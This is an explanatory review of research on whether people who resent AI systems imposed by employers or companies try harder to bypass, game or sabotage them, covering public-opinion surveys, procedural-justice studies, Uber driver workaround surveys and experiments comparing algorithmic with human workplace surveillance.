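# Public resentment of imposed AI and its effect on how hard people try to subvert it

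## The claim, and the words needed to test it

Many people now have to deal with AI systems that an employer, bank, recruiter or city chose for them. Some of them bypass, game, deceive or damage these systems. In spring 2026, some companies were asking staff to write up their working methods so that AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) could copy them. Deng Xiaoxian, a Chinese product manager, judged the logic "unfair" and built a counter-tool within days, as Hou reported in *AI clones spark debate on workplace ethics* (2026). The tool rewrites a document so that it still looks professional but no longer contains the expertise the company wanted.

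Resentment is a natural explanation for the case, but it assumes that people who resent an AI system try harder to subvert it. That assumption involves five linked steps, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

| Step | Evidence it needs |
| --- | --- |
| An operator imposes an AI system on people | Facts about their options: what it costs them to refuse, to leave or to get a human instead |
| They judge the deployment illegitimate | Answers about the operator's right to use the system, kept apart from answers about how well it works |
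| They resent it | Anger with a culprit, as opposed to unease about AI at large |
| They put more effort into subverting it | Records of conduct, compared with people who face the same system and stand to gain as much, but accept it |
| The extra effort does harm | A measured loss of accuracy, money, safety or service to others |

The link from resentment to effort is the hardest to establish. Showing that people try harder requires a comparison, and what people say they would do to a system is weak evidence of what they do. The causation may also be reversed, since someone who already cheats a system for money has a good reason to call it unfair afterwards. Unlike a survey taken at a single moment, an experiment that varies only how an operator introduces a system avoids this problem. Harm must also be shown separately, because bypassing a system sometimes leaves everyone better off, including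 the operator.

Deng's tool is evidence for only part of the chain. The demand on workers is real, and Deng's anger is on record. Caixin Global's *When employees leave, their AI clones carry on working* (2026) reports that the tool drew over 4 million views, but that doesn't show how many people used it, and Hou names no company that lost anything because of it. Workers may also have a simpler motive than resentment, since holding back expertise makes them harder to replace. Caixin Global describes a companion tool that helps workers hand over their standard procedures but keep their rarest skills to themselves, which looks more like job protection than revenge.

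### Terms, and some cases that strain them

An *imposed deployment* is an AI system that the people subject to it did not choose and cannot avoid without serious loss. Because the definition depends on people's options, the same program can be imposed on some people and not on others. At a gaming media company in Shandong, according to Hou, a departing employee consented to the AI clone that now answers colleagues' routine questions. The clone would be imposed on an employee who had to supply the same material to keep a job. A Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026) describes another clear case, in which some employers require staff to use a set number of tokens (the small units of text that language models process) or spend a certain amount of time on AI platforms.

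*Perceived legitimacy* is a person's judgement that whoever runs a system has the right to use it as they do. It differs from finding the system useful, accurate or likeable. A driver can hate speed cameras but accept that the police have the right to install them. Someone who enjoys a shop's recommendations may still think the shop had no right to collect the data behind them.

*Resentment* is anger at being wronged by someone, here by whoever imposed the system. *Reactance* is psychologists' term for a related urge to restore a freedom that one feels has been taken away. A caller who wants a human operator mainly because that option is gone shows reactance, even if they don't think anyone did anything wrong.

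*Adversarial use* means any deliberate act to make a system fail, or to make it serve ends its operator forbids. *Avoidance* ranks below it and means refusing or leaving a system without trying to corrupt it. Three kinds of act rank above avoidance, in ascending order. A *workaround* is getting a task done by a route that the system or its rules were meant to close. *Gaming* is feeding a system what it rewards to gain an undeserved result. *Sabotage* is acting to make a system work worse, whether or not the person gains from it. Deception, or giving the system false information, is a method that can serve any of these three. These terms describe what a person does and leave the motive open. If sabotage meant "damage done in anger", the claim that anger causes sabotage would be true by definition and nobody could test it.

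If an operator offers a human to anyone who asks, a customer who keeps repeating "agent" to its automated phone line is accepting that offer, which is avoidance. The same act is a workaround if the operator built the line to keep callers away from staff. Researchers need to know the operator's rules to classify the act, and counts of "bypass attempts" that ignore those rules will mix avoidance with workarounds.

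Using a better but unapproved AI tool is also a workaround, and workers often do it to serve their employer. This may be common. In a Gallup survey reported by HR Dive, almost half of US workers said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 37% said their employer had implemented AI to improve productivity, efficiency and quality, and 23% did not know. Gallup inferred that some workers use personal tools, or use AI without knowing what their organisation is doing with it. Using a banned tool counts as adversarial use if the worker knows about the ban, even if they feel no resentment, but not if they have never heard of it.

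An applicant who hides keywords in a CV is gaming the system if the result is undeserved, but a qualified applicant may only be trying to get past a crude filter. Disabling a machine is sabotage even if the person does it for fun and has no grievance.

*Inhibition* is whatever holds a person back from doing wrong when they have the chance, such as guilt, fear of being judged or a sense of duty to obey. *Algorithmic control* is the use of software to assign, guide, rate or discipline workers. A *threat model* is a statement of who is expected to attack a system, and with what aims, skill and persistence.

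### An accounting device

The rival explanations are easier to keep apart if each has a place in one sum. The following rule is this reference's own, a way of keeping accounts and not a finding. A person subverts a system when

private gain + value of hitting back > expected cost + inhibition.

Expected cost is the trouble of subverting the AI plus the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. Inhibition is whatever would still hold a person back if subverting the AI were no trouble and carried no risk of punishment.

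Illegitimacy can act on two of these terms. It makes hitting back worth more, because people have a wrong to answer, and it lowers inhibition by weakening their sense of a duty to obey. Poor service raises private gain, because a caller who escapes a useless bot gets the problem solved. Weak guilt towards machines also lowers inhibition, however fairly the operator behaves, so a drop in inhibition does not by itself show that legitimacy matters.

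Suppose an employer requires ten hours a week on an AI platform, and workers can pad the log. Padding saves one worker time worth 4 units. It takes effort equivalent to 1 unit and carries a one-in-five chance of a 10-unit penalty, so the expected loss is 1 + 2 = 3. Inhibition is 3.

| Worker | Gain | Hitting back | Cost | Inhibition | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepts the quota | 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 4 < 6: complies |
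| Thinks the quota illegitimate | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 5 > 4.5: pads the log |
| Accepts the quota, gains more by padding | 7 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 7 > 6: pads the log |

The worker who thinks the quota illegitimate pads the log only because both terms changed. With only the wish to hit back, the reasons to pad would total 5 and the reasons not to would total 6. With only the weaker sense of duty, the totals would be 4 and 4.5. The worker who gains more from padding does it with neither term changed, and the two padded logs look the same to a manager.

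These two workers differ in how they respond when something changes. If the employer doubles the chance of detection, the expected cost rises to 5 and both stop (5 against 6.5, and 7 against 8), provided the extra checking does not itself look illegitimate. If the employer instead consults the staff and wins them over, the resentful worker goes back to complying, while the one with more to gain carries on as before. An act that brings the person nothing, not even amusement, would be another sign of a wish to hit back, since little else is left on the left-hand side of the sum.

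The rule determines whether a person acts, but the claim is about how hard people try. Weaker inhibition may only lead more people to act, each doing the minimum that benefits them. Or the value of hitting back may keep growing with the damage done, which gives a resentful person a reason to continue after the private gain has run out. An operator needs to expect more attackers in the first case and more persistent ones in the second.

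### How widespread the resentment is

Many Americans dislike AI in general. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys with randomly recruited samples and found more negative views than positive ones in all five. Question wording changed the size of the gap. In Pew Research Center's June 2026 survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle answer. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 55% expected more harm than good from AI and 34% expected the reverse.

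Public concern about AI has risen less steadily than talk of a growing backlash suggests. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) reports that Pew's "more concerned" share jumped from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. *Americans Cool Toward AI* (Gallup, 2026) puts the share who say AI does more harm than good at 39%, up from 31% a year earlier but no higher than the 40% of 2023. Adults under 30 are an exception, with the share rising from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026.

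Anger is closer to resentment than concern is, and it has risen. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that the share of US adults angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in summer 2026, in a non-random online sample. Among Gen Z respondents to a Gallup survey, the share rose from 22% to 31% in a year, according to Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026). One of the survey's sponsors headlined its release *Gen Z Resentment Toward AI Grows as Adoption Stagnates* (2026), but the anger figures don't establish resentment in the sense used here. Gallup researcher Zach Hrynowski suggested to Axios that worsening prospects for entry-level workers may be driving the anger, and a graduate can be angry about the job market without resenting whoever runs their bank's chatbot.

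Objection to having AI imposed is a separate matter, and the data on it are less complete. In a 2025 Pew survey, 57% of US adults felt they had little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives, and 61% wanted more control, up from 55% in 2024 (New Space Economy, 2025). Yet 73% would let AI help them at least a little with daily tasks, so wanting more control is clearly not the same as disliking the technology. In Change Research's *Americans Feel AI’s Impact and Worry About the Future* (2026), voters were asked how they use AI, and some of those who avoid it complained that companies force it on them through search engines and built-in features. These answers come closest to the resentment that the claim requires, but Change Research did not publish how many voters gave them.

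People also distinguish between using AI and being judged by it. In the Rutgers survey, 72% had used a major AI tool, but fewer than one in ten would let AI alone decide who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or an earlier medical procedure. Depending on the decision, 45% to 54% would exclude AI entirely. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, found the public most open to AI translating for patients and least open to it deciding insurance claims. More than 73% of 2,122 adults told Johns Hopkins researchers they want a legal right to deal with a real person in medicine, court, schools and benefits offices. The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* (2026) noted that even those who view AI most positively shared this demand. These answers bear on legitimacy more directly than the concern figures do, although some respondents may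 object only because they expect AI to make mistakes.

According to *Media Monitor* (2026), MIT Technology Review drew the stronger conclusion that people are frustrated less with the technology than with companies' efforts to push it everywhere. Its evidence was that use and dislike of AI are rising together. This is consistent with the conclusion, but it would also be consistent with a public that finds chatbots useful and fears for its jobs. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that about six in ten adults are not confident that US companies will develop and use AI responsibly. This low trust does not settle the question either, because a person can expect a company to do something badly and still accept its right to do it.

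The best general figure on how people respond to imposed AI concerns avoidance. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 2,055 UK adults, in which 70% thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid exposure to AI even if they wanted to, and 42% said they deliberately limit how much they use. The most common reason for limiting use was concern about privacy, security and compliance (29%), followed by a preference for their existing ways of working (22%). Some of those who cited privacy may be objecting to the operator's right to the data, but preferring existing ways of working need not involve a grievance.

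## Does perceived legitimacy predict workarounds?

The American psychologist Tom Tyler gave the best-known account of why people might obey an authority that cannot catch them. Nagin and Telep (2020), in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, quote the premise of his book *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) that citizens who regard the authorities as legitimate believe they ought to follow the law, "regardless of potential for punishment". Under the accounting rule, this is a claim about inhibition. It matters for AI systems because operators cannot see every workaround.

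Tyler traced legitimacy mainly to *procedural justice*, meaning fair treatment by whoever makes a decision, and less to whether the decision goes a person's way. Its usual elements are voice (a chance to give one's side), neutrality, respect and an explanation of the reasons. Mazerolle and colleagues (2013), in *Procedural justice and police legitimacy*, list trustworthy motives as the fourth element, which giving reasons can help to show. Suppose a delivery company suspends a courier because a photo check failed. The courier has voice if someone listens to the complaint that the light was bad, and neutrality if every courier faces the same rule. Tyler's theory predicts that the courier will then accept the decision more readily, even if the suspension stands.

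Research on policing shows that perceived fair treatment and legitimacy go together. The tie between legitimacy and actually obeying the law is much weaker. Walters and Bolger (2018), in *Procedural justice perceptions, legitimacy beliefs, and compliance with the law*, pooled 64 studies covering 112,313 people and reported these average correlations:

| Link | All studies | Studies that followed people over time |
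| --- | --- | --- |
| Procedural justice and legitimacy | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Legitimacy and compliance | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Procedural justice and compliance | 0.10 | 0.06 |

The square of a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. At a correlation of 0.14, legitimacy beliefs account for about 2% of the variation in compliance, and at 0.23 they account for about 5%. The correlation also varied a good deal between samples. In European Social Survey data, it was 0.17 in Spain and Ireland, but legitimacy and compliance were not correlated in Ukraine.

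Legitimacy predicted compliance better over time than on a single day, which is odd because answers given together normally agree more closely. Walters and Bolger had only seven samples for the over-time figure and asked for replication, and an adjustment for missing studies lowered it to 0.19. In the studies over time, fair treatment no longer predicted compliance once Walters and Bolger accounted for legitimacy. This fits Tyler's view that fair treatment increases compliance by making authorities seem more legitimate.

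A less hopeful reading is that legitimacy scales measure a settled attitude to authority. In an earlier study, Walters followed 1,142 young men with long records of delinquency. Their legitimacy beliefs at 18 predicted how fairly they felt treated at 19, but how fairly they felt treated at 18 did not predict their later legitimacy beliefs. Walters suspected that low scores on the legitimacy scale reflected hostility to authority. If so, someone who dislikes bosses, police and software would score low on legitimacy and break more rules, and explaining an AI deployment better might not change either.

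### Is it cause or association?

Nagin and Telep accept that the associations exist but see little evidence that fairer treatment by the police raises legitimacy and so reduces crime. They say their objection goes beyond the lack of randomised trials. People form their views of the police over a lifetime, from family, community and history, and a few courteous encounters may do little to change them. Nagin and Telep also doubt that respectful policing does much to prevent violence and theft, since the laws against those acts have a legitimacy that does not depend on the police. *The limits of procedural justice* similarly argues that three decades of research have tied perceived fairness to legitimacy but offer little evidence that deliberate efforts at fair policing will substantially improve cooperation.

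These objections may be weaker for algorithms. Few people inherit their opinion of a dispatch app from their family, and hardly anyone thinks it is inherently wrong to turn down a distant fare. When people see nothing inherently wrong in breaking a rule, any duty they feel to follow it has to come from seeing whoever made it as legitimate. Legitimacy could therefore matter more on a platform than in criminal law, although this is an argument by analogy.

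In 2017, Tyler replied to Nagin and Telep that experiments and other causal studies, some from outside policing, already justify acting on the theory. In a thesis that drew on a randomised Scottish police trial and five experiments with online participants, Posch similarly concluded that the causal evidence supports a central role for procedural justice. Researchers at the University of Chicago Urban Labs also see growing laboratory evidence that fair treatment changes what people think of the police, but they consider it unclear whether the same happens in real encounters.

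Field trials complicate both camps' positions. Weisburd, Telep and colleagues (2022), in *Reforming the Police Through Procedural Justice Training*, randomly assigned crime hot spots in several cities to officers with or without intensive training in procedural justice. The trained officers treated people more fairly and made far fewer arrests, and crime at their hot spots fell by 14% relative to the others. Residents there were less likely to think that the police harassed people, but they did not rate police legitimacy significantly higher. Mazerolle and colleagues had reviewed earlier police programmes and found that these also improved compliance and cooperation without raising legitimacy. Perhaps fair treatment reduces rule-breaking in some other way, or perhaps legitimacy rose among the few people who would otherwise have offended, and a survey of residents missed it.

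### Uber drivers and the app that manages them

Wiener, Cram and Benlian (2021), in *Algorithmic control and gig workers*, ran the most direct test of this question on an algorithm. They surveyed 621 active Uber drivers in the United States in April and May 2019 about two kinds of algorithmic control. *Gatekeeping* controls who may start or keep driving, for instance through background checks or by matching a live photo to the driver's profile. *Guiding* shapes how drivers work, through passenger ratings, badges, advice, and running totals of trips and earnings.

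The researchers built their legitimacy score from drivers' judgements of whether the controls left them enough autonomy, were fair, and invaded their privacy. Drivers answered most questions on a seven-point scale of agreement. Fairness correlated most strongly with the combined score, at 0.90, compared with 0.70 for privacy and 0.19 for autonomy. A low score therefore means that a driver finds the app unfair and intrusive. This is close to, but not the same as, judging that Uber has no right to use it, since a driver may call passenger ratings unfair only because they are inaccurate.

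For workarounds, the team adapted questions from a study of office software. They defined a workaround as a conscious change to how one works that the organisation neither expects nor specifies. Their main estimates were:

| Link | Estimate |
| --- | --- |
| More gatekeeping → legitimacy | −0.388 |
| More guiding → legitimacy | +0.482 |
| Higher legitimacy → workaround use | −0.554 |
| Higher legitimacy → intention to keep driving for Uber | +0.582 |

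The units are standard deviations, which measure how widely answers spread around the average. Drivers who scored one standard deviation above average on perceived legitimacy reported workaround use about half a standard deviation below average, after adjustment for nine other factors, including age, income, experience and job satisfaction. The full model accounted for 32% of the variation in workaround use.

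The positive figure for guiding control was unexpected given earlier research on Uber, which had mostly recorded complaints about constant surveillance, secrecy and dehumanisation. Wiener and colleagues had predicted it, reasoning that drivers value clear, immediate feedback on their performance. Gatekeeping offers no such benefit, and drivers may experience it as permanent probation.

Multiplying the coefficients along the links roughly estimates how each kind of control affects workarounds through legitimacy. One standard deviation more gatekeeping goes with 0.21 more workaround use (−0.388 × −0.554), and the same increase in guiding goes with 0.27 less. But among drivers who judged the app equally legitimate, those who perceived more guidance reported more workarounds. One possible reason is that more instructions give drivers more to work around, even if they don't object to them.

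Stress may also lead drivers to use workarounds. *Examining the Impact of Algorithmic Control on Uber Drivers' Technostress* (Cram, Wiener and colleagues, 2022) also reports on 621 Uber drivers in the United States, and the matching number suggests that both papers used the same survey, but this one explains workarounds by the stress of working under algorithmic control. Gatekeeping and guiding, two forms of that control, were each associated with more of the stress that people find threatening and more of the kind that motivates them. The paper also reports evidence against the common assumption that transparency reduces the threatening kind. A stressed driver may use a workaround to get through a shift without having any opinion on whether Uber's control is legitimate. If the same survey answers fit both the stress and the legitimacy explanations, we can't use that fit to decide which is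 correct.

Uber is also a mild case of imposed deployment. Drivers sign up voluntarily, and 37% of the sample also drove for its rival Lyft, so many had an alternative. The survey's concept of a workaround is broad, too. Wiener and colleagues' examples include drivers keeping their own trip logs and dash-cam footage in case of a dispute, which protects the drivers without making the app work less well.

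### Crowdworkers and a smaller group of drivers

Two later surveys used the same idea of legitimacy. One, *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance* (van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden, 2025), covered 435 European crowdworkers, who do paid tasks over the internet, in three waves. Workers who perceived more algorithmic surveillance reported less trust and fairness and more worry about privacy. These judgements predicted whether they intended to comply with the surveillance, alter it or resist it. The damage to trust and fairness was greater among workers who felt that the system judged them out of context, but their privacy worries rose less, perhaps because data without context reveals less about a person.

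The other survey, *The Influence of Algorithmic Control on Gig Drivers’ Coping Behavior* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2024), covered 197 ride-hailing drivers. It found that drivers who perceived more algorithmic control thought it fairer and were happier with how it treated their privacy. Drivers who thought it fair complied more, and those who were happy with how it treated their privacy used fewer workarounds.

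All three surveys link a worse opinion of the system to less obedience, but their results differ on whether control itself causes the bad opinion. This may be largely because the researchers asked about different things. Van Zoonen and colleagues asked about surveillance, which people tend to dislike, while Li and colleagues asked about control in general. The Uber survey suggests that a general measure combines practices with opposite effects. Workers seem to object more to being watched or shut out than to being told how they are doing.

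It is also unclear which judgement matters most. Fairness dominates the legitimacy score in the Uber survey, but in the smaller survey privacy was associated with fewer workarounds. A driver can comply by accepting every trip and still work around the app by hiding information from it. If the smaller survey's result holds, a platform could gain cooperation by treating drivers fairly and still face evasion from those who want to keep their data private. However, the smaller survey had 197 respondents, so a correlation would have to reach about 0.14 to be distinguishable from chance, and the survey could have missed a modest effect of fairness on workarounds.

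### Other ways to get the same answers

*How Transparency and Value Affect Platform Workers’ Workaround Use and Continuance Intention* (2025), another survey study, says that workers' reactions to algorithmic control are well understood but the causes of those reactions are unclear. Wiener and colleagues also acknowledge that a survey taken at one moment can test only associations, and that their causal explanation comes from their theory.

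This evidence relies on what workers said about themselves. The Uber drivers answered anonymously, and the researchers included ten true-or-false questions to detect people who give flattering answers about themselves. Adjusting for those scores did not change which links were statistically significant. Even so, loyal drivers may forget their shortcuts and angry ones may exaggerate theirs. The crowdworkers reported only intentions, which are less direct evidence of conduct, although Walters and Bolger found no significant difference between studies of intentions and studies of behaviour.

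Company records are an imperfect substitute. Cameron and Rahman (2022), in *Expanding the Locus of Resistance*, cite research on call-centre staff who hung up on rude callers in ways managers could not track. Platforms watch their workers more closely than most employers do, but their logs will still miss the people who hide best, who are the most important to include in a threat model.

Reverse causation is harder to rule out. Some drivers may cheat for money and call the app unfair afterwards, and others may think worse of gatekeeping because it suspended them for breaking a rule. To test for this, Wiener and colleagues built a second model in which workarounds and the intention to keep driving influenced perceived legitimacy. It fitted the data less well than their original model, with total squared errors of 0.316 against 0.244, so they preferred the original. But fit alone cannot show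 which way the causation runs. A factor that neither model includes, such as general hostility to authority, could produce both the low opinion and the workarounds.

Perceived legitimacy and workarounds may also affect each other. Dasgupta, Carbery and colleagues (2026) interviewed 37 managers at food and grocery delivery platforms for *Algorithmic management and worker agency*. They describe how platforms notice acts of resistance, interpret them and respond. If a platform responds by tightening its gatekeeping, drivers may judge it less legitimate and turn to further workarounds. A survey taken partway through this cycle would show the Uber pattern whether the cycle had started with a grievance or with easy money.

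Shared-method bias can also distort a correlation when the same person supplies both measures in one sitting. A disgruntled driver may rate the app poorly on every question and also exaggerate their rule-breaking. Wiener's team checked whether any single factor explained more than half of the variation in the answers, and the largest explained about 30%. But a factor below that threshold could still create a misleading correlation. If general discontent accounted for 25% of the variation in both the legitimacy score and the workaround score, it would by itself produce a correlation of −0.25 (√0.25 × √0.25, negative because discontent lowers one score and raises the other). Bias can also hide a real link, since people who agree with every statement will score high on both. Questioning the crowdworkers in three waves reduces the influence of a bad day, but a lasting temperament could still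 affect all their answers.

The Uber estimate is about four times the size of the 0.14 that Walters and Bolger found for legitimacy and obeying the law. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because one is a plain correlation and the other comes from a model with many adjustments. Crime is also rare in most samples, which keeps correlations with it low. The gap could mean that legitimacy matters more where rules have little moral force of their own, or equally that using a single questionnaire inflated the Uber figure.

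Even a proven causal link between perceived legitimacy and workarounds would not show that resentment makes people try harder. Wiener and colleagues did not measure anger, and Tyler's theory, which is about the duty to obey, explains why a driver might no longer feel bound to comply but not why anyone would go to extra trouble to retaliate. The survey also did not measure what each driver stood to gain from a workaround, which is the most obvious rival explanation. The nearest substitute is income, and somewhat surprisingly, drivers from richer households reported more workarounds.

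### An experiment that would settle it

A delivery platform introducing a new dispatch system could run a much better test. It would randomly divide its couriers into groups and pair the groups. In each pair, one group would choose between several workable versions of the rules and hear the reasons for them. The other would get the version its partner group chose, with no say and no explanation. Both groups in a pair would have the same pay, checks and right of appeal, so only the way the rules were introduced would differ. In half of the pairs, the pay scheme would give couriers more to gain from a common workaround.

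Before anyone had a chance to cheat, researchers would ask all the couriers whether the company had the right to use the system. They would ask separately how useful it was, how angry it made them and how likely they thought they were to get caught. Asking beforehand would ensure that the answers weren't grievances invented later to excuse a workaround. The question about getting caught is needed because explaining the rules may also make couriers think the company is watching more closely.

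The researchers would then watch what couriers did, partly through test orders that couriers could not tell from real ones. Some orders would include a workaround that brought the courier no benefit. Others would block the obvious shortcut, so that researchers could count how many more times a courier tried. The trial would need about 900 couriers in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the share who used a workaround in a given month, from 20% under imposed rules to 15% among those who had a say. It would need more if couriers copied others in their group.

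If resentment drives effort, couriers under imposed rules should keep trying after a failure, and some should use the workarounds that gain them nothing. If illegitimacy only weakens the sense of duty, more of these couriers should take the profitable shortcut, but they should give up when it stops working. If private gain explains everything, how the rules were introduced should make no difference, and couriers should cheat more only when they have more to gain.

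## Whether workplace surveillance provokes rule-breaking

Experiments on workplace monitoring give better evidence of cause than surveys, which can link a low opinion of an app to more workarounds but can't show which came first. Several teams have randomly chosen whom to watch, or who does the watching, and then recorded what people did. Monitoring is common. *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules* (Thiel, Bonner and colleagues, 2022) reports that global demand for monitoring software more than doubled in April 2020. One marketing company in Florida installed software that captured each employee's screen every ten minutes, and used the results to rate productivity and find rule-breakers.

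Employers buy most monitoring tools to raise output and deter misconduct. In *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance*, Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) set out and then test the economic argument that employees will do as little as their salary allows, and that monitoring makes this harder to hide. Monitoring should also raise the expected penalty for breaking a rule. If it provokes rule-breaking instead, something else must outweigh that deterrent.

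### How monitoring could backfire

Surveillance may provoke rule-breaking through reactance, the urge to restore a lost freedom. Schlund and Zitek (2024), in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, list the forms reactance can take: refusing to do what the watcher wants, doing what the watcher forbids, and criticising the source of the threat. They expected software to provoke more reactance than a human supervisor. People tend to think that software measures behaviour without grasping its context, and they overestimate how well another person understands their intentions. When software monitors them, they may therefore feel they have to act in exactly the way that scores well. Feeling constrained does not always lead to defiance, though. One student who took exams under algorithmic monitoring described an extreme form of compliance: "I try to become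 like a mannequin during tests now."

Thiel and colleagues propose that monitoring may weaken workers' sense of responsibility for their own conduct, because they leave it to the monitor to judge what is right. People normally behave well partly out of that sense of responsibility and partly out of fear of punishment. A clerk who would never have padded an expense claim may come to think that catching false claims is the software's job, and that anything it lets through is allowed. This can happen even if the clerk has no grievance.

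Resentment could also provoke rule-breaking directly. Workers may take monitoring as a sign of distrust and mistreat the employer in return, which Siegel and colleagues describe as an attempt to restore balance in the relationship.

These mechanisms should produce different kinds of misconduct. Reactance should lead workers to resist the surveillance itself by complaining, evading it or openly defying it. Losing their sense of responsibility should lead them to commit whatever wrong is tempting, including cheating that benefits them and barely affects the employer. Resentment should lead them to hurt the employer even when they gain little.

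Deterrence counteracts these effects, but only for misconduct that the monitoring can detect. In the earlier example of the padded log, doubling the chance of detection added 2 units to the expected penalty. Software that doubled it would make padding more likely only if lower inhibition and a stronger wish to hit back together outweighed those 2 units. The software would not change the expected penalty for misconduct it cannot detect, such as taking office supplies home, so any loss of inhibition would make that misconduct more likely. Monitoring could therefore reduce the kinds of misconduct it detects and increase others.

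### Software compared with a human supervisor

Schlund and Zitek ran four experiments on whether people respond differently to surveillance by AI than by humans. In the first, 107 US adults who had experienced both wrote about a time when AI had monitored and evaluated them and a time when a person had. They rated how much autonomy they had felt and how much they had wanted to resist by criticising the monitoring, trying to "game" it, avoiding it, or finding an organisation that didn't use it.

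In the second experiment, 157 students joined group video calls to think up themes for a theme park, believing that either a research assistant or an AI was watching them live. The AI was just a Zoom account that the researchers had labelled "AI Technology Feed". After three minutes, the supposed watcher told every group that its members were not coming up with enough ideas. Each student then had five minutes alone to invent attractions for the park, and could comment on the study afterwards.

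The research assistant had spoken the message in person and left the call in between, while the AI account had stayed on the call and sent its message as text. A third experiment, with 117 participants, removed these differences by having both watchers stay on the call as silent feeds and send written messages.

| Measure | Type of evidence | Software | Human |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experiment 1: felt autonomy (1–7) | Memory | 2.81 | 3.32 |
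| Experiment 1: wish to resist (1–7) | Memory | 3.54 | 2.93 |
| Experiment 2: criticised the surveillance | Conduct | 30.9% | 6.6% |
| Experiment 2: ideas produced alone | Conduct | 6.07 | 8.37 |
| Experiment 3: felt autonomy (1–7) | Rating just afterwards | 3.91 | 4.61 |
| Experiment 3: criticised the surveillance | Conduct | 11.7% | 0% |
| Experiment 3: ideas produced alone | Conduct | 6.18 | 7.74 |

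All these differences are statistically significant. The two live experiments recorded how people behaved, which is rare in this field. Students who thought an AI was watching produced 27% fewer ideas in the second experiment and 20% fewer in the third. Schlund and Zitek count this as resistance because the watcher had demanded more ideas.

The third experiment casts doubt on that reading. Participants who felt less autonomous were more likely to criticise the surveillance, as reactance predicts, but they did not produce fewer ideas. Schlund and Zitek accept that something else may explain the drop, such as unease at a cold observer or trouble concentrating. A count of ideas doesn't show whether students held back on purpose, which would be a mild form of sabotage, or simply couldn't concentrate.

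Only the question about gaming describes an adversarial act. The students broke no rule by criticising the surveillance, because the researchers had invited comments. In the first experiment, the average wish to resist software was 3.54 on a scale with a midpoint of 4, so people leaned slightly against resisting. People also chose their own memories, so some may have compared an automated exam monitor with a friendly shift manager.

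None of the four experiments included an unmonitored group. They suggest that people react worse to surveillance by software than by a human, but they can't show whether surveillance itself makes people behave worse.

### Whether the purpose of monitoring matters

In the fourth experiment, 814 US adults imagined working as telephone sales representatives. They read that either an algorithm or a person would analyse a sample of their calls, either to evaluate their performance or to give them feedback for their own development. Schlund and Zitek expected the developmental purpose to help most when an algorithm did the analysis, since feedback that no other person sees carries no risk of embarrassment.

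That is roughly what happened. When the purpose was evaluation, people expected less autonomy under software than under a human (2.49 against 2.85). When it was development, there was no clear difference (3.18 against 3.03, a gap that could easily be chance). The developmental purpose also lowered people's intention to quit, from 5.20 to 4.34 under software and from 4.92 to 4.55 under a human.

The purpose of the monitoring mattered more than whether software or a human did it. When the purpose was evaluation, software monitoring raised the intention to quit by only 0.28 of a point compared with human monitoring, and the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.072). Quitting is also a form of avoidance rather than adversarial use, and nobody in the experiment had a real job to quit. The result gives some reason to think people tolerate monitoring better when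 it helps them, but it doesn't show that they would cheat it less.

By contrast, Raveendhran and Fast (2021), in *Humans judge, algorithms nudge*, found across five experiments with 3,499 participants that people accepted tracking more readily from an algorithm than from a person. In the first, 117 students chose which version of an app would track them during an upcoming test, and 79.4% chose the one run solely by an algorithm over the one that involved a human analyst. In the second, 215 MBA students compared two job offers that differed only in whether an algorithm or a person would analyse data from a badge that tracked their social interactions. They preferred the company that used an algorithm, where they expected to have more autonomy and to worry less about what others thought of them.

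Schlund and Zitek explain the difference between the two sets of results by the purpose of the monitoring. In their view, Raveendhran and Fast studied mostly developmental settings, such as an app that helps students improve. The main threat in those settings is embarrassment in front of another person, which monitoring by an algorithm avoids. When an employer uses the results to judge people, the main threat is an unfair score, and people trust a human more than software to make allowances. For example, a smartwatch that fails to record a bicycle ride is a minor nuisance to someone tracking their own fitness but a bigger problem for someone whose insurance discount depends on the record.

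This explanation fits most of the experiments, but Raveendhran and Fast had already varied the purpose of the tracking in their third one. They asked 1,101 employed US adults to imagine wearing a badge that tracked their interactions at work. Some read that the company would use the data only for their personal development, and others read that it would use the data for business and personnel decisions.

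| Measure and stated purpose (1–7 scales) | Software | Human |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Schlund and Zitek, intention to quit: evaluation | 5.20 | 4.92 |
| Schlund and Zitek, intention to quit: development | 4.34 | 4.55 |
| Raveendhran and Fast, willingness to accept: personnel and business decisions | 2.91 | 2.59 |
| Raveendhran and Fast, willingness to accept: development | 3.28 | 2.81 |

People still preferred the algorithm when the data affected personnel decisions, although purpose alone should have led them to prefer the human. Their preference was slightly weaker than in the developmental condition (0.32 of a point against 0.47), but the difference was not statistically significant.

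Whether people prefer to be tracked by a human or an algorithm may also depend on what is tracked. Few people want a colleague in human resources to study how they chat to others, but a sales representative may want a person who can tell a difficult call from a badly handled one. In Raveendhran and Fast's fifth experiment, however, people still preferred the algorithm when asked about a watch that tracked call-centre work. That programme was optional and promised higher bonuses, so it was hardly imposed. Experience may also change people's minds. Schlund and Zitek's students had just received an unfavourable verdict when they criticised the AI, and one complained that it "wasn't that accurate", whereas Raveendhran and Fast mostly asked people about tracking they had only read about.

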